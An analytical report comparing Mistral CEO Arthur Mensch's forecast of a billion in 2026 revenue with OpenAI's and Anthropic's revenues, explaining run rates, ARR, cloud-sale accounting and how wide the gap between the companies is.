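# Mistral's 2026 revenue forecast compared with OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues

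## What Mensch forecast and how the three companies earn money

On 22 January 2026 Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French artificial intelligence (AI) developer Mistral, forecast that the company would pass a billion in revenue by the end of the year. Mistral is the most highly valued AI developer in Europe, and some companies and governments buy from it to depend less on US suppliers. Its revenue therefore bears on whether a European developer can afford to build models as capable as the best American ones, and on how far its customers can do without American models. Mistral is usually compared with two US companies, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

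In an interview with Bloomberg's television channel at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Mensch was asked whether Mistral had a revenue goal for the year. "We should cross a billion by the end of the year," he answered, according to the transcript on Dailymotion. Asked next about capital expenditure, the money a company spends on lasting equipment, he again said "around a billion", this time for clusters of AI chips, some of them in data centres that Mistral rents. He named no currency for either sum. When the interviewer repeated the investment as "one trillion euros", Mensch corrected the number but not the currency.

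The news agency AFP clarified that the forecast was in euros in a report that appeared the next day as Citizen Digital's *French AI firm Mistral expects Ksh.150 billion in 2026 revenue* (2026). AFP wrote that Mistral should "top one billion euros" in revenue and would probably spend about the same on chips and the infrastructure around them. It added that this income would still leave Mistral "far behind American competitors such as OpenAI and Anthropic", although most of the sector had yet to make a profit. "Far behind" may understate the gap. Anthropic took in about $17 billion between July and September alone, as Rijo (2026) reported from its stock-market filing in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year in November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion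 Through November* (2026).

At its first conference in Paris in May, Mistral repeated the target as €1 billion in revenue for 2026, according to VentureBeat (2026). Mensch's original wording is less precise, since "cross a billion" could refer either to a full year's sales or to December's sales multiplied by 12.

### The three companies

Mensch founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. Mensch had been an AI researcher at Google's DeepMind, and the other two at Meta. By May 2026 the company had about 1,000 employees. It builds large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to write, analyse and program, as well as models for speech and for reading documents. Its assistant, Vibe, called Le Chat until May 2026, is much less well known than ChatGPT. 24matins' *Mistral AI accélère sur l’IA d’entreprise et la souveraineté européenne* (2026)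 reports that Claude models are more popular even around Station F, the Paris start-up campus. Mistral's business is with large organisations. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, which announced a €3 billion share sale in September 2026, says the company has more than 125 global enterprises as customers, including Airbus, the bank HSBC and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, which is also a large shareholder. Mistral also sells to governments, and is working with France, Luxembourg, Singapore, Morocco, Greece and Slovakia on services for their citizens.

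Researchers led by Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in 2021 and founded Anthropic in San Francisco. It is a public benefit corporation, legally obliged to balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic sells one family of models, Claude, as an assistant for web and phone, a programming tool called Claude Code, and direct access for software developers, who can also use Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Businesses provide most of the revenue. According to Rijo's account of the filing, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the twelve months to September 2026, and about 250 of them each brought in more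 than $10 million.

OpenAI, the oldest of the three, started in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and became widely known when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by Sacra, which researches private companies. OpenAI has the largest consumer audience of the three, but like the other two it now relies on business customers. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that they supplied more than half of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, a share OpenAI had expected to reach only by the end of the year. Blake attributes this to the company's newer models, its programming agents and ChatGPT Work, a product for office tasks. An agent is a model that carries out a job over many steps, opening files and running programs as it goes.

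### Running a model and renting one

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, software adjusts these numbers repeatedly as the model processes its training data. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Both use compute, the industry's word for chips and data centres and also for the amount of calculation they do. Mistral trains models at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, and in May 2026 announced another site nearby for inference alone. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, and by extension their developers. Training such models takes a great deal of compute, and serving them to millions of people takes a great deal more.

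An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes. In *Mistral*, a short profile for TIME, Ostrovsky (2026) describes these as models "anyone can download, modify, and run". A customer can therefore run inference on its own machines and keep its data on site.

The French bank BNP Paribas, Mistral's first customer, runs Mistral's models on its own premises to meet strict security rules. It has built agents on them for the identity checks that banks must make on clients. A representative of the bank said that the agents had cut the share of incomplete client files from 80% to 10% and the processing time from weeks to days. The bank's corporate and investment arm offers language models to its staff through a platform that now reaches 65,000 users. These figures are promotional, as they come from a video that Mistral showed at its own conference, but they do establish that a large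 bank can run such models in-house at scale. Mistral has also supplied companies with models for their own servers without publishing the weights, so private installation does not require open weights.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their leading models. Customers use the models through an API, which lets their software send requests over the internet to a data centre where the model runs and receive the answers. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, builds its product on models it buys from the US developers. When Anthropic released a competing legal product, Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. A customer in that position can change supplier fairly quickly, but it cannot take the old supplier's model with it.

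The seller meters this traffic in tokens, the short pieces of text (often a word or part of a word) that the model reads and writes. Customers pay for both input and output tokens, usually at different prices.

### What Mistral charges for

A developer that gives away its models' weights has to earn money from something else. Mensch told Bloomberg that he expects models to become free eventually, and Mistral has built its business around helping customers use them. Sacra's *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI* traces this focus to the rise of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose releases of December 2024 and January 2025 were, in Sacra's judgement, the cheapest and most capable open models then available. Mistral could no longer win simply by publishing the best free model outside the closed American laboratories, so it turned to selling private installations, software tools and on-site support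 to banks, industrial groups and shipping companies.

Part of Mistral's revenue comes from licences, whose terms vary by model. Mistral Small 4, released in March 2026, has a standard open-source licence that allows free commercial use, while its largest model, Large 4, has a licence that Mistral wrote itself. In January Maddyness, a French publication on start-ups, listed licences for companies' own applications first among Mistral's sources of income, followed by business and consumer subscriptions to its assistant. In May those subscriptions cost $14.99 a month for an individual and $24.99 per user for a team, with negotiated prices for large companies. By July, according to 24matins, Mensch was saying that Mistral makes its money by installing its models and its platform for agents on customers' own infrastructure.

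Alongside the licence, Mistral sells model training and custom development. Its product Forge lets an organisation train a model on its own data, and Ericsson and the European Space Agency were among the first to use it. Mistral also has teams that build agents and business applications for customers. Their work with ASML produced a tool that helps field engineers find faults in chip-making machines. An ASML representative said at the May conference that the tool worked 120 times faster than the existing method with similar accuracy. Mensch said in Davos that Mistral is equipping 200,000 HSBC employees with tools for everyday tasks. Such contracts resemble a software consultancy's more than a consumer internet company's. They tie Mistral closely to each client and require people as well as chips.

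Mistral's newest line of business is selling computing capacity through what it calls an AI cloud, which lets customers train and run models in Mistral's data centres. Lacroix, the company's technical chief, told the May conference that Mistral was building this capacity partly to secure supply for its customers during a shortage. In July, Microsoft agreed to use some of it. Unlike with a model licence, Mistral must buy or rent the hardware before it can charge customers for using it.

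Mistral does not publish how much each of these lines brings in. In Davos, Mensch gave only a rough breakdown by customers' motives. He said about 25% of the business came from customers who were concerned with owning the technology and controlling when it is turned on and off. The other 75% came from customers who wanted to adapt the models closely and get help producing a working result, and who were also attracted by lower cost. These are round numbers from a television interview, given by someone with a product to sell. Still, his estimate suggests that most of Mistral's business comes from something other than European unease about the United States, contrary to the common picture of the company.

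If 125 enterprise customers supplied all of €1 billion in annual revenue, each would pay €8 million on average. The true average is lower because consumers, governments and smaller firms also contribute, but the forecast still depends on a fairly small number of large contracts.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI charge for

Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging customers for how much they use. Usage charges made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions the other 21%, according to Sacra, which draws on the company's filing. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) also reports that most third-quarter revenue came from tokens.

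Sacra lists Opus 5.5, a model for demanding professional work, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Someone who submits a 3,000-token document and gets a 500-token answer pays about two cents. A programming agent that reads two million tokens of code, test results and its own earlier notes during a job, and writes 100,000, costs $10 before any discount. An employee who gives an agent a few such jobs a day can spend more in a week than a Claude Pro subscriber, at $20 a month, spends in half a year.

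This is why Anthropic's revenue could grow much faster than its number of customers. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes calls Claude Code the biggest driver of growth and points to the rising number of tokens that each task consumes. Anthropic reports "net revenue retention" of about 900%, meaning that existing customers spend, on average, roughly nine times as much as a year before. Charging by the token also has drawbacks. Anthropic estimated that price cuts alone took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters, and its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of sales over the nine months. Subscriptions give steadier income, and for large companies Anthropic combines the two, charging a fee for each employee's account and then for the tokens that employee uses.

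OpenAI has the same two sources of income and is adding a third. Individuals and companies subscribe to ChatGPT, and developers pay by the token for its models. OpenAI has not listed its shares, and much of what is public about its finances comes from reports of what it tells investors, so the split between subscriptions and metered use is less clear than Anthropic's. But OpenAI is moving towards the kind of sales on which Anthropic grew. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the increase to demand for the company's recent models and its products for business. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) also credits lower prices and agents that automate customers' work.

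OpenAI has begun testing advertisements as a new source of revenue in the free version of ChatGPT and in Go, one of its subscription tiers. This lets it earn money from people who would never pay for tokens. Anthropic responded with a Super Bowl campaign promising to keep Claude free of ads. Neither Anthropic nor Mistral has an audience that would make advertising as valuable as it is for OpenAI. OpenAI is now under pressure to earn more from its existing audience. In early December, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026), the company was asking employees to concentrate on raising revenue in the short term instead of adding users.

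## Annual revenue, run rate and what would make the forecast true

The two readings of Mensch's January forecast require very different amounts of revenue. If he meant €1 billion of sales during 2026, Mistral would have to end the year with sales running at roughly €2 billion a year. If he meant that December's sales, multiplied by 12, would come to €1 billion, €600 million to €700 million over the whole year would probably be enough.

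### How companies measure sales

Booked revenue is the sales a company records in its accounts for a finished period, such as a calendar year. If r₁ is the revenue for January, r₂ for February and so on, then:

booked revenue = r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₂

A company generally books revenue as it delivers what it has sold, which may be long after the customer signs or pays. If a bank buys a one-year software licence for €1.2 million on 1 October and pays at once, the supplier books €300,000 that year and €900,000 the next. Auditors check booked revenue, which makes it the most reliable of the common measures, but it is slow to reflect growth. When sales multiply within a year, the annual total combines small early months with large late ones, so it understates how big the company has become.

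A run rate, also called annualised revenue, is the sales of a short recent period scaled up to twelve months:

run rate = revenue in the period × (12 ÷ number of months in the period)

Run rate is more up to date than booked revenue, but it assumes the recent period was typical. A company can also choose which period to scale up to a full year, and choosing a good month gives it a more impressive figure to publicize.

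Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is a run rate that counts only the sales a company expects to repeat:

ARR = one month's revenue from subscriptions and other continuing contracts × 12

Suppose a customer pays Mistral €50,000 a month all year for a licence, plus €100,000 a month from January to June for building a custom model. The customer pays €150,000 in June, which gives an annual run rate of €1.8 million. The ARR is €600,000, a third of the run rate, because it excludes the custom work, which will end. Mistral books €1.2 million in revenue over the year.

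Accounting rules do not define ARR, so companies decide what counts as recurring. One may include usage charges that a customer could stop paying at any time, and another may include signed contracts that customers have not started paying for. The press also uses "ARR" and "run rate" interchangeably. In February 2026 Mensch told the Financial Times that Mistral had an "annualised run rate" of more than $400 million, as Sharecast News (2026) reported. Sacra estimates Mistral's ARR at the same amount. If Mistral had any one-off sales at the time, that amount cannot be both its run rate and its ARR.

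### OpenAI's run rates

A run rate can be much higher than a year's revenue, as OpenAI's 2025 figures show. Sacra puts the company's annualised revenue for 2025 at $20 billion. The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, gives its audited revenue for the year as $13.07 billion. OpenAI did not publish that number, but the writer Ed Zitron reported it and the Financial Times verified it. Treating the run rate as the year's revenue would overstate it by about half. In 2026, OpenAI's run rate of about $50 billion is also well above its full-year projection of about $35 billion.

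OpenAI annualises its revenue by multiplying four weeks' sales by 13, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, which cites The Information. Anthropic does the same for part of its revenue and adds a month's subscriptions multiplied by 12. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, draws on the Wall Street Journal and describes OpenAI's method slightly differently, as income from active subscriptions plus a projection of a year's usage based on recent data. The two descriptions are compatible, and in both the usage-based part is less certain, since a company running programming agents may double its usage or switch to another supplier. Landymore adds that some investors would like a clearer picture than annualised revenue gives them.

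Advertising in ChatGPT is a more extreme case. At the end of August, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that its advertisements had reached a run rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch. If OpenAI used its four-week method, it needed only about $77 million of sales in four weeks to reach that rate. In early December its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the run rate at $3 billion. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that it was $2 billion before the holiday season and jumped after Cyber Monday, 30 November, when American shops discount heavily online and advertisers compete for space.

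EconoTimes does not report which period Friar scaled up, but it was probably very short. At $2 billion a year, ChatGPT's advertisements bring in about $5.5 million a day. To raise a four-week total by half, OpenAI would have needed two extra weeks' worth of ordinary sales within a few days. If Friar extrapolated from a single day, OpenAI needed only $8.2 million on that day, so an extra $2.7 million of sales on the busiest day of the season would have added $1 billion to the annualized figure.

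These run rates are also much higher than the revenue they imply for 2026. If advertising sales rose steadily from nothing in mid-February to an annual pace of $1 billion at the end of August and $2 billion at the end of November, then held at $3 billion throughout December, OpenAI would book about $900 million for the year. According to Axios (2026), the company had told investors to expect $2.5 billion. OpenAI therefore probably earned well under half of its target, even though the $3 billion run rate exceeds it.

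### Sales through cloud partners

Two companies can also book different revenue for the same sale. Many customers buy Claude or OpenAI's models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which bill the customer and keep a share. A developer that records such a sale gross counts the customer's full payment as revenue and the cloud company's share as a cost, while one that records it net counts only what it receives.

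Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and then an expense for the provider's cut. If that cut were $20 (an invented figure), a company recording net revenue would record $80. Both would have $80 left, so the choice changes revenue but not profit.

OpenAI uses both methods. It pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to The Decoder, but reports the total before that payment. When Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud service, OpenAI counts only the 20% it receives. So $100 spent on an OpenAI model through Azure adds $20 to OpenAI's revenue, while $100 spent on Claude there adds $100 to Anthropic's.

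Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* notes that American accounting rules permit both treatments. The choice depends on whether the developer is the "principal" in the sale or an "agent". Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that the test concerns who controls the client relationship and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the principal and treats the cloud companies as distributors. This is defensible, but it makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI than it would if both used the same method. Anthropic also classes the cloud companies' shares as sales and marketing costs, so they do not reduce its gross margin, the part of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service.

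This matters less for Mistral, much of whose business consists of installing models on customers' own machines, where no cloud company takes a cut.

### What Mistral has said about its revenue

Mistral's public figures form an uneven series. They come from interviews and funding announcements, in two currencies and under several names.

The earliest run-rate figure is the least certain. According to Sharecast News, Mistral's run rate was $20 million in February 2025. The Decoder's *Europe's Mistral AI likely surpasses $100 million in sales amid global growth*, citing the Financial Times, reported later in 2025 that annual sales had probably passed $100 million and that Mensch said revenue had tripled since early in the year. Tripling $20 million would give only $60 million, not $100 million. Latka's *Mistral AI revenue, valuation & funding*, a page from a site that tracks private companies,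 gives a starting point of $60 million in March 2025. Mistral's growth to $400 million was therefore either twentyfold or less than sevenfold, depending on the starting figure, so the twentyfold increase in Sharecast's report deserves some caution.

In September 2025 Mistral reported ARR of €300 million, according to Maddyness. That is about $350 million at the September 2026 exchange rate, and more than three times the sales the Financial Times had estimated not long before. Mistral has not explained the jump. It may have counted contracts it had signed but not yet begun to deliver; The Decoder mentions recent contracts worth several hundred million dollars. Or its sales may have grown sharply over the summer.

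Growth then appears to have slowed. Mistral's published figure rose by only about 15% in five months, from €300 million in September to the $400 million that Mensch gave in February 2026. He said "north of $400m", so the actual figure may have been higher, and the two figures may not measure the same thing. Even so, Mistral's published figures were rising by less than 3% a month when Mensch made his forecast. They would have to rise by about 9% a month from February to reach $1 billion by the end of December.

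Mistral's latest statement came in September 2026, when it raised €3 billion. Landauro and Howcroft report in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* that its finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, told Reuters the company was on track for $1 billion of ARR by the end of the year. That target is easier to reach than the €1 billion in 2026 revenue that Mistral had repeated in May. ARR is a pace that the company needs to reach only at the end of the year, and $1 billion was then worth about €860 million. The article gives the size of the share sale in euros, so the dollar target is probably Bergqvist's own figure and not a conversion.

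### What the forecast requires

Booked revenue for a year is the average of the run rate over that year, so a starting run rate and an assumption about how sales grow are enough to calculate what each reading of the forecast requires.

Let a be the run rate at the start of the year and b the run rate at the end. If sales rise by the same amount each month, the average lies halfway between the two:

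booked revenue = (a + b) ÷ 2

If they rise by the same percentage each month, more of the growth comes late and the average is lower:

booked revenue = (b − a) ÷ ln(b/a)

If a is $400 million and b is $1 billion, straight-line growth gives $700 million of booked revenue. For constant percentage growth, b/a is 2.5 and its natural logarithm (ln) is 0.916, so dividing the $600 million difference between a and b by 0.916 gives about $655 million.

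OpenAI's 2025 figures offer a rough check on this method. Sacra put the company's run rate at $20 billion at the end of the year, up 233%, which implies about $6 billion a year earlier. Straight-line growth between the two would give 2025 revenue of $13 billion, and constant percentage growth would give $11.6 billion. The audited figure was $13.07 billion. One company in one year proves little, but the method seems to give sensible estimates for a fast-growing AI developer.

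The same formulas also work in reverse, giving the closing run rate from the booked revenue. The table shows four readings of the forecast, all starting from $400 million. Where a cell has two figures, the first assumes linear growth and the second assumes constant percentage growth.

| Reading of the forecast | Run rate at the end of December | Booked revenue in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A pace of $1 billion a year in December | $1 billion | $700 million or $655 million |
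| A pace of €1 billion a year in December | $1.16 billion | $780 million or $715 million |
| $1 billion booked during 2026 | $1.6 billion or $2 billion | $1 billion |
| €1 billion booked during 2026 | $1.9 billion or $2.55 billion | $1.16 billion |

The forecast is hardest to meet if it means booking €1 billion in revenue during 2026. Monthly sales would then have to end the year at nearly five times their starting level, or more than six times if they grew by a constant percentage, which would be about 17% a month. The forecast is easiest to meet if it means reaching an annualized pace of $1 billion by the end of the year. Monthly sales would then have to reach two and a half times their starting level, which requires growth of about 8% a month.

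These results assume that Mistral's run rate was $400 million on 1 January. Mensch gave that figure in February, but Sacra's estimate for January is the same. If the true starting point was $450 million, the closing run rate needed to book €1 billion falls only slightly, to between $1.9 billion and $2.4 billion. The results also use September's exchange rate. The timing of growth matters more. If Mistral won most of its new business in the spring, it would book more than the table shows for the same closing run rate, and if large contracts started in December, it would book less. Still, if the run rate never rose above its closing level of $1 billion, the year's revenue could not exceed $1 billion.

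The calculation also treats ARR as if it covered all of Mistral's sales, which it probably does not. Companies normally leave one-off projects, such as Mistral's custom model training, out of ARR, and these projects could in principle close the gap. With a year-end ARR of $1 billion, Mistral would need about $460 million of non-recurring sales to book €1 billion if ARR grew in a straight line, or a little over $500 million if it grew at a constant percentage rate. At least 40% of its revenue for the year would then be non-recurring. Mistral sells a good deal of consultancy, but that share seems too high for a company that presents itself to investors through its recurring revenue.

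Renting out computing capacity is harder to classify. Microsoft's July agreement to use Mistral's data centres is worth billions of dollars, according to Landauro and Howcroft. A multi-year lease is recurring revenue by most definitions, so one large contract could raise the total substantially. If Microsoft were to pay $2 billion over five years, for example, the deal would add $400 million to ARR, two thirds of the increase that Mistral needs. Depending on how it defines ARR, Mistral could count that sum when the contract was signed or only when the data centre opened. It would book revenue only once Microsoft could use the machines.

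### Whether the forecast can be judged yet

As of early December 2026, the forecast is unconfirmed. Mistral does not appear to have published a revenue figure since Bergqvist's statement in September, which gave a target but not the company's current revenue. On the paths in the table, a company on track for $1 billion would have had a run rate of roughly $750 million to $810 million by September. Latka updated its page at the end of October, but its latest entry was still the $400 million from February. Audited accounts for 2025 would be a firmer starting point, but they do not seem to be public either.

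Mistral could plausibly reach an annual pace of $1 billion in December, since the finance chief repeated that target four months before the deadline, just as new investors were buying shares. But it is unlikely to book €1 billion during 2026. Bergqvist's target is the best evidence against this, because a company that expected to take in €1 billion this year would normally have passed $1 billion of ARR long before December, unless one-off work made up a very large part of its sales.

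It is unclear whether Mensch meant annual revenue or a run rate. His February figure was a run rate in dollars, as is Bergqvist's target, so Mensch may have had a dollar run rate in mind in Davos. But AFP, and later Mistral itself, described the forecast as annual revenue in euros. A forecast of annual revenue will be tested by Mistral's 2026 accounts, which cannot appear before 2027. If the forecast was for a run rate, Mistral could announce in January that it had succeeded, using a period and a definition of recurring sales that it chooses itself.

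## How far Mistral's revenue is from Anthropic's and OpenAI's

If Mistral books the full €1 billion in 2026, Anthropic's revenue for the year will be about 46 times as large, and OpenAI's about 30 times. If Mistral only reaches a pace of $1 billion a year in December, which is more likely, the multiples rise to roughly 80 and 50. Mistral's figure is a target, while Anthropic's revenue is the best documented of the three because the company had to publish its accounts to sell shares.

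### Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales in 2026

Anthropic had revenue of $4.731 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Sacra, and $11.555 billion in the second and $16.956 billion in the third, according to Rijo, for a nine-month total of $33.24 billion. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports revenue of $1.16 billion for the first half of 2025. Auditors have not yet checked the 2026 figures, but the figures appear in a prospectus, and American law makes a company liable to investors for false statements in a prospectus. They are therefore much more reliable than any public figures for OpenAI or Mistral.

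Anthropic's run rate is higher than these quarterly results suggest. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, reports that the company put it at about $81 billion on 31 October, and calculates that it was about $71 billion a month earlier. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives $67.8 billion. Most of the difference arises because the company was growing quickly and a quarter's sales reflect the pace in mid-August. Anthropic also warns that nobody has independently verified the run rate and that it can include sales to customers later found to have broken the company's usage rules.

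OpenAI publishes no accounts, but the figures it gives investors usually reach the press within a day or so. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) collects them. Revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter, up 18% from the first, and $10 billion in the third. First-quarter revenue was therefore about $5.7 billion ($6.7 billion ÷ 1.18), which makes about $22.4 billion over nine months. Unnamed people first gave the third-quarter figure, but OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, also gave it in an interview, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (21世纪经济报道, 2026). The first-quarter figure is the least certain of the three because it is calculated from two rounded numbers.

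OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Forlini describes that run rate as about 20% below what OpenAI had expected, which implies an expected run rate of a little over $60 billion. EconoTimes instead applies the 20% shortfall to the quarter's overall performance. The Journal partly attributes the stagnation to a poor reception for GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. If the run rate holds through December, OpenAI will book $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter and $34.9 billion for the year, close to its full-year projection of about $35 billion.

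Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's in the second quarter. Part of its lead comes from counting sales through cloud companies in full. According to Franzen, the prospectus shows that sales, marketing and partnership costs, which include the cloud companies' cut, were $3.17 billion in the first half of the year, or 19% of revenue. Even if all of that went to cloud companies, and the proportion was the same in the third quarter, Anthropic would have been left with about $13.7 billion for the quarter, still well above OpenAI's $10 billion. The choice of method makes little difference to the comparison with Mistral, since it could lower the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to Mistral's from 68 to 55 at the lowest.

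### The ratios

The table converts €1 billion to $1.16 billion, at September's exchange rate of €0.86 to the dollar. Mistral has published no actual revenue since February, so every row except January's compares the American companies' revenue with the revenue Mistral hopes to reach.

| Measure | Mistral | OpenAI | OpenAI ÷ Mistral | Anthropic | Anthropic ÷ Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run rate around January 2026 | $0.4 billion | $20 billion | 50 | $9 billion | 23 |
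| Latest run rate (Mistral: December target) | $1 billion | $50 billion | 50 | $81 billion | 81 |
| Third-quarter revenue × 4 (Mistral: December target) | $1 billion | $40 billion | 40 | $67.8 billion | 68 |
| Booked revenue, January to September (Mistral: full-year target) | $1.16 billion | $22.4 billion | 19 | $33.24 billion | 29 |
| Booked revenue, full year (estimates; Mistral: target) | $1.16 billion | $34.9 billion | 30 | $53.5 billion | 46 |

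The nine-month row understates the gap because it compares twelve months of Mistral's sales with nine months of the other companies'. The last row corrects this. Its figure for Anthropic is based on sales staying at October's pace throughout the fourth quarter, which adds $20.25 billion. If Anthropic kept growing after October, 46 is too low.

The full-year row still uses a generous figure for Mistral, €1 billion in revenue. If Mistral books only $655 million to $700 million, which is consistent with a December run rate of $1 billion, Anthropic's revenue will be 76 to 82 times Mistral's, and OpenAI's will be 50 to 53 times. These multiples are close to the run-rate comparison in the second row, so 50 times for OpenAI and 80 times for Anthropic are reasonable single figures for the gap.

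Mistral's run-rate target is for the end of December, while Anthropic's figure is for the end of October. If Mistral grew steadily to $1 billion, its run rate would have been about $860 million to $900 million at the end of October, and Anthropic's was 90 to 94 times that.

In the third quarter, Anthropic took in $184 million a day ($16.956 billion ÷ 92 days), enough to reach €1 billion in a little over six days. OpenAI took in $109 million a day and needed almost eleven days. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue over nine months. They spent roughly $1.7 billion each on average, more than Mistral hopes to earn from all its customers in a year. In October alone, Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion, ten times Mistral's target for December.

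### Faster growth and a wider gap

Mistral reportedly grew twentyfold in the year to February 2026, from $20 million to $400 million, which was faster than Anthropic grew. Anthropic's run rate was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and had passed $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. So Anthropic went from 50 times Mistral's size to about 23 times, and by that measure Mistral was catching up quickly.

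Measured in dollars, it fell much further behind. Mistral added $380 million of annual sales and Anthropic added $8 billion, so the distance between them grew from $980 million to $8.6 billion. This happens whenever a small company chases a much larger one. If Anthropic is k times Mistral's size, the dollar gap narrows only when

Mistral's percentage growth > k × Anthropic's percentage growth

With Anthropic's revenue at 50 times Mistral's (k = 50) and growing by 800%, Mistral would have had to grow by 40,000% in the year to keep the absolute gap from widening. Twentyfold growth, an increase of 1,900%, was far too little.

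Changes in the revenue ratio show which company is growing faster, and the ratio would eventually reach one if the smaller company kept growing faster. The dollar gap matters more for purchases whose price doesn't depend on the buyer's size, such as a training run or a data centre, because two companies training the same model pay about the same amount regardless of how fast they are growing.

How much the ratio has improved depends on the doubtful starting figure. Latka puts Mistral's revenue at $60 million in March 2025. Anthropic's was then between the $1 billion of January and the $4 billion it reached in July, perhaps $2 billion, or about 33 times Mistral's. A fall in the ratio from 33 to 23 is a much smaller improvement than a fall from 50 to 23.

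In 2026 Anthropic's lead over Mistral widened on both measures. Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold between January and October, while Mistral's target requires 2.5-fold growth over the whole year. The ratio between the two companies therefore rose from about 23 to 81. Much of the increase came early in the year. Anthropic's first-quarter revenue was equivalent to $18.9 billion a year, so Anthropic was probably already more than 40 times as large as Mistral by the middle of that quarter, around the time Mensch gave his $400 million figure.

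Sacra estimated OpenAI's run rate at $20 billion at the end of 2025, 50 times Mistral's. It has since grown to $50 billion, the same two-and-a-half-fold growth Mistral is targeting, so the ratio will end the year at 50 again if Mistral meets its target. The dollar gap would still grow from $19.6 billion to $49 billion. Measured from OpenAI's first-quarter revenue, which amounts to $22.7 billion a year, the ratio would narrow slightly, from 57 to 50. If Mistral has in fact stayed near $400 million, OpenAI is now 125 times its size and Anthropic about 200 times.

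### How long catching up would take

The time needed to catch up depends on the present ratio and on how fast each company grows. If Mistral multiplies its sales by m each year and its rival multiplies its own by a, then:

years to catch up = ln(k) ÷ ln(m ÷ a)

Suppose first that Mistral reaches $1 billion in December 2026 and keeps multiplying its sales by 2.5 every year, the growth its 2026 target requires, while OpenAI and Anthropic stop growing. Mistral would match OpenAI's present $50 billion after 4.3 years (ln 50 ÷ ln 2.5), in spring 2031, and Anthropic's $81 billion after 4.8 years, that autumn.

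If the American companies grew by 50% a year, far slower than either has grown in 2026, and Mistral multiplied its sales by 2.5 every year, Mistral would need 7.7 years to reach OpenAI and 8.6 to reach Anthropic. Its annual sales would then have to be about $1.1 trillion to match OpenAI's and $2.6 trillion to match Anthropic's. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, took in $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Ehsan, or $184 billion at an annual pace, so matching OpenAI would take about six times the sales of AWS. No company could plausibly keep up Mistral's growth rate for that long. In practice, the American companies would stay ahead indefinitely unless Mistral grew much faster than it plans to.

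A complete standstill is also unlikely, though more plausible for OpenAI than it would have been in the summer. OpenAI's revenue was flat for two months after rising by almost half in the preceding quarter, and The Straits Times reports that this revenue was nearly three times its level a year earlier. If growth resumes at even 10% a year, OpenAI will add $5 billion in annual sales, and Mistral will have to multiply its own sales by six in that year to keep the dollar gap from growing.

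Anthropic's growth has slowed too. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that its quarterly growth fell from about 144% to 47%. Price cuts explain little of the slowdown. They reduced revenue by $600 million, more than Mistral's entire annual pace in February, but growth would have been only about 52% without them. In *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, Williams (2026) suggests that sales may keep growing exponentially, or that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products could be close to saturation. The October run rate supports the first possibility, at least for a while, because it rose 14% in a month, which amounts to 48% over a quarter, no slower than the quarter before. But one month is weak evidence. Anthropic expects its run rate to grow more slowly, perhaps much more slowly, and MarketWatch quotes its warning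 to investors that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all".

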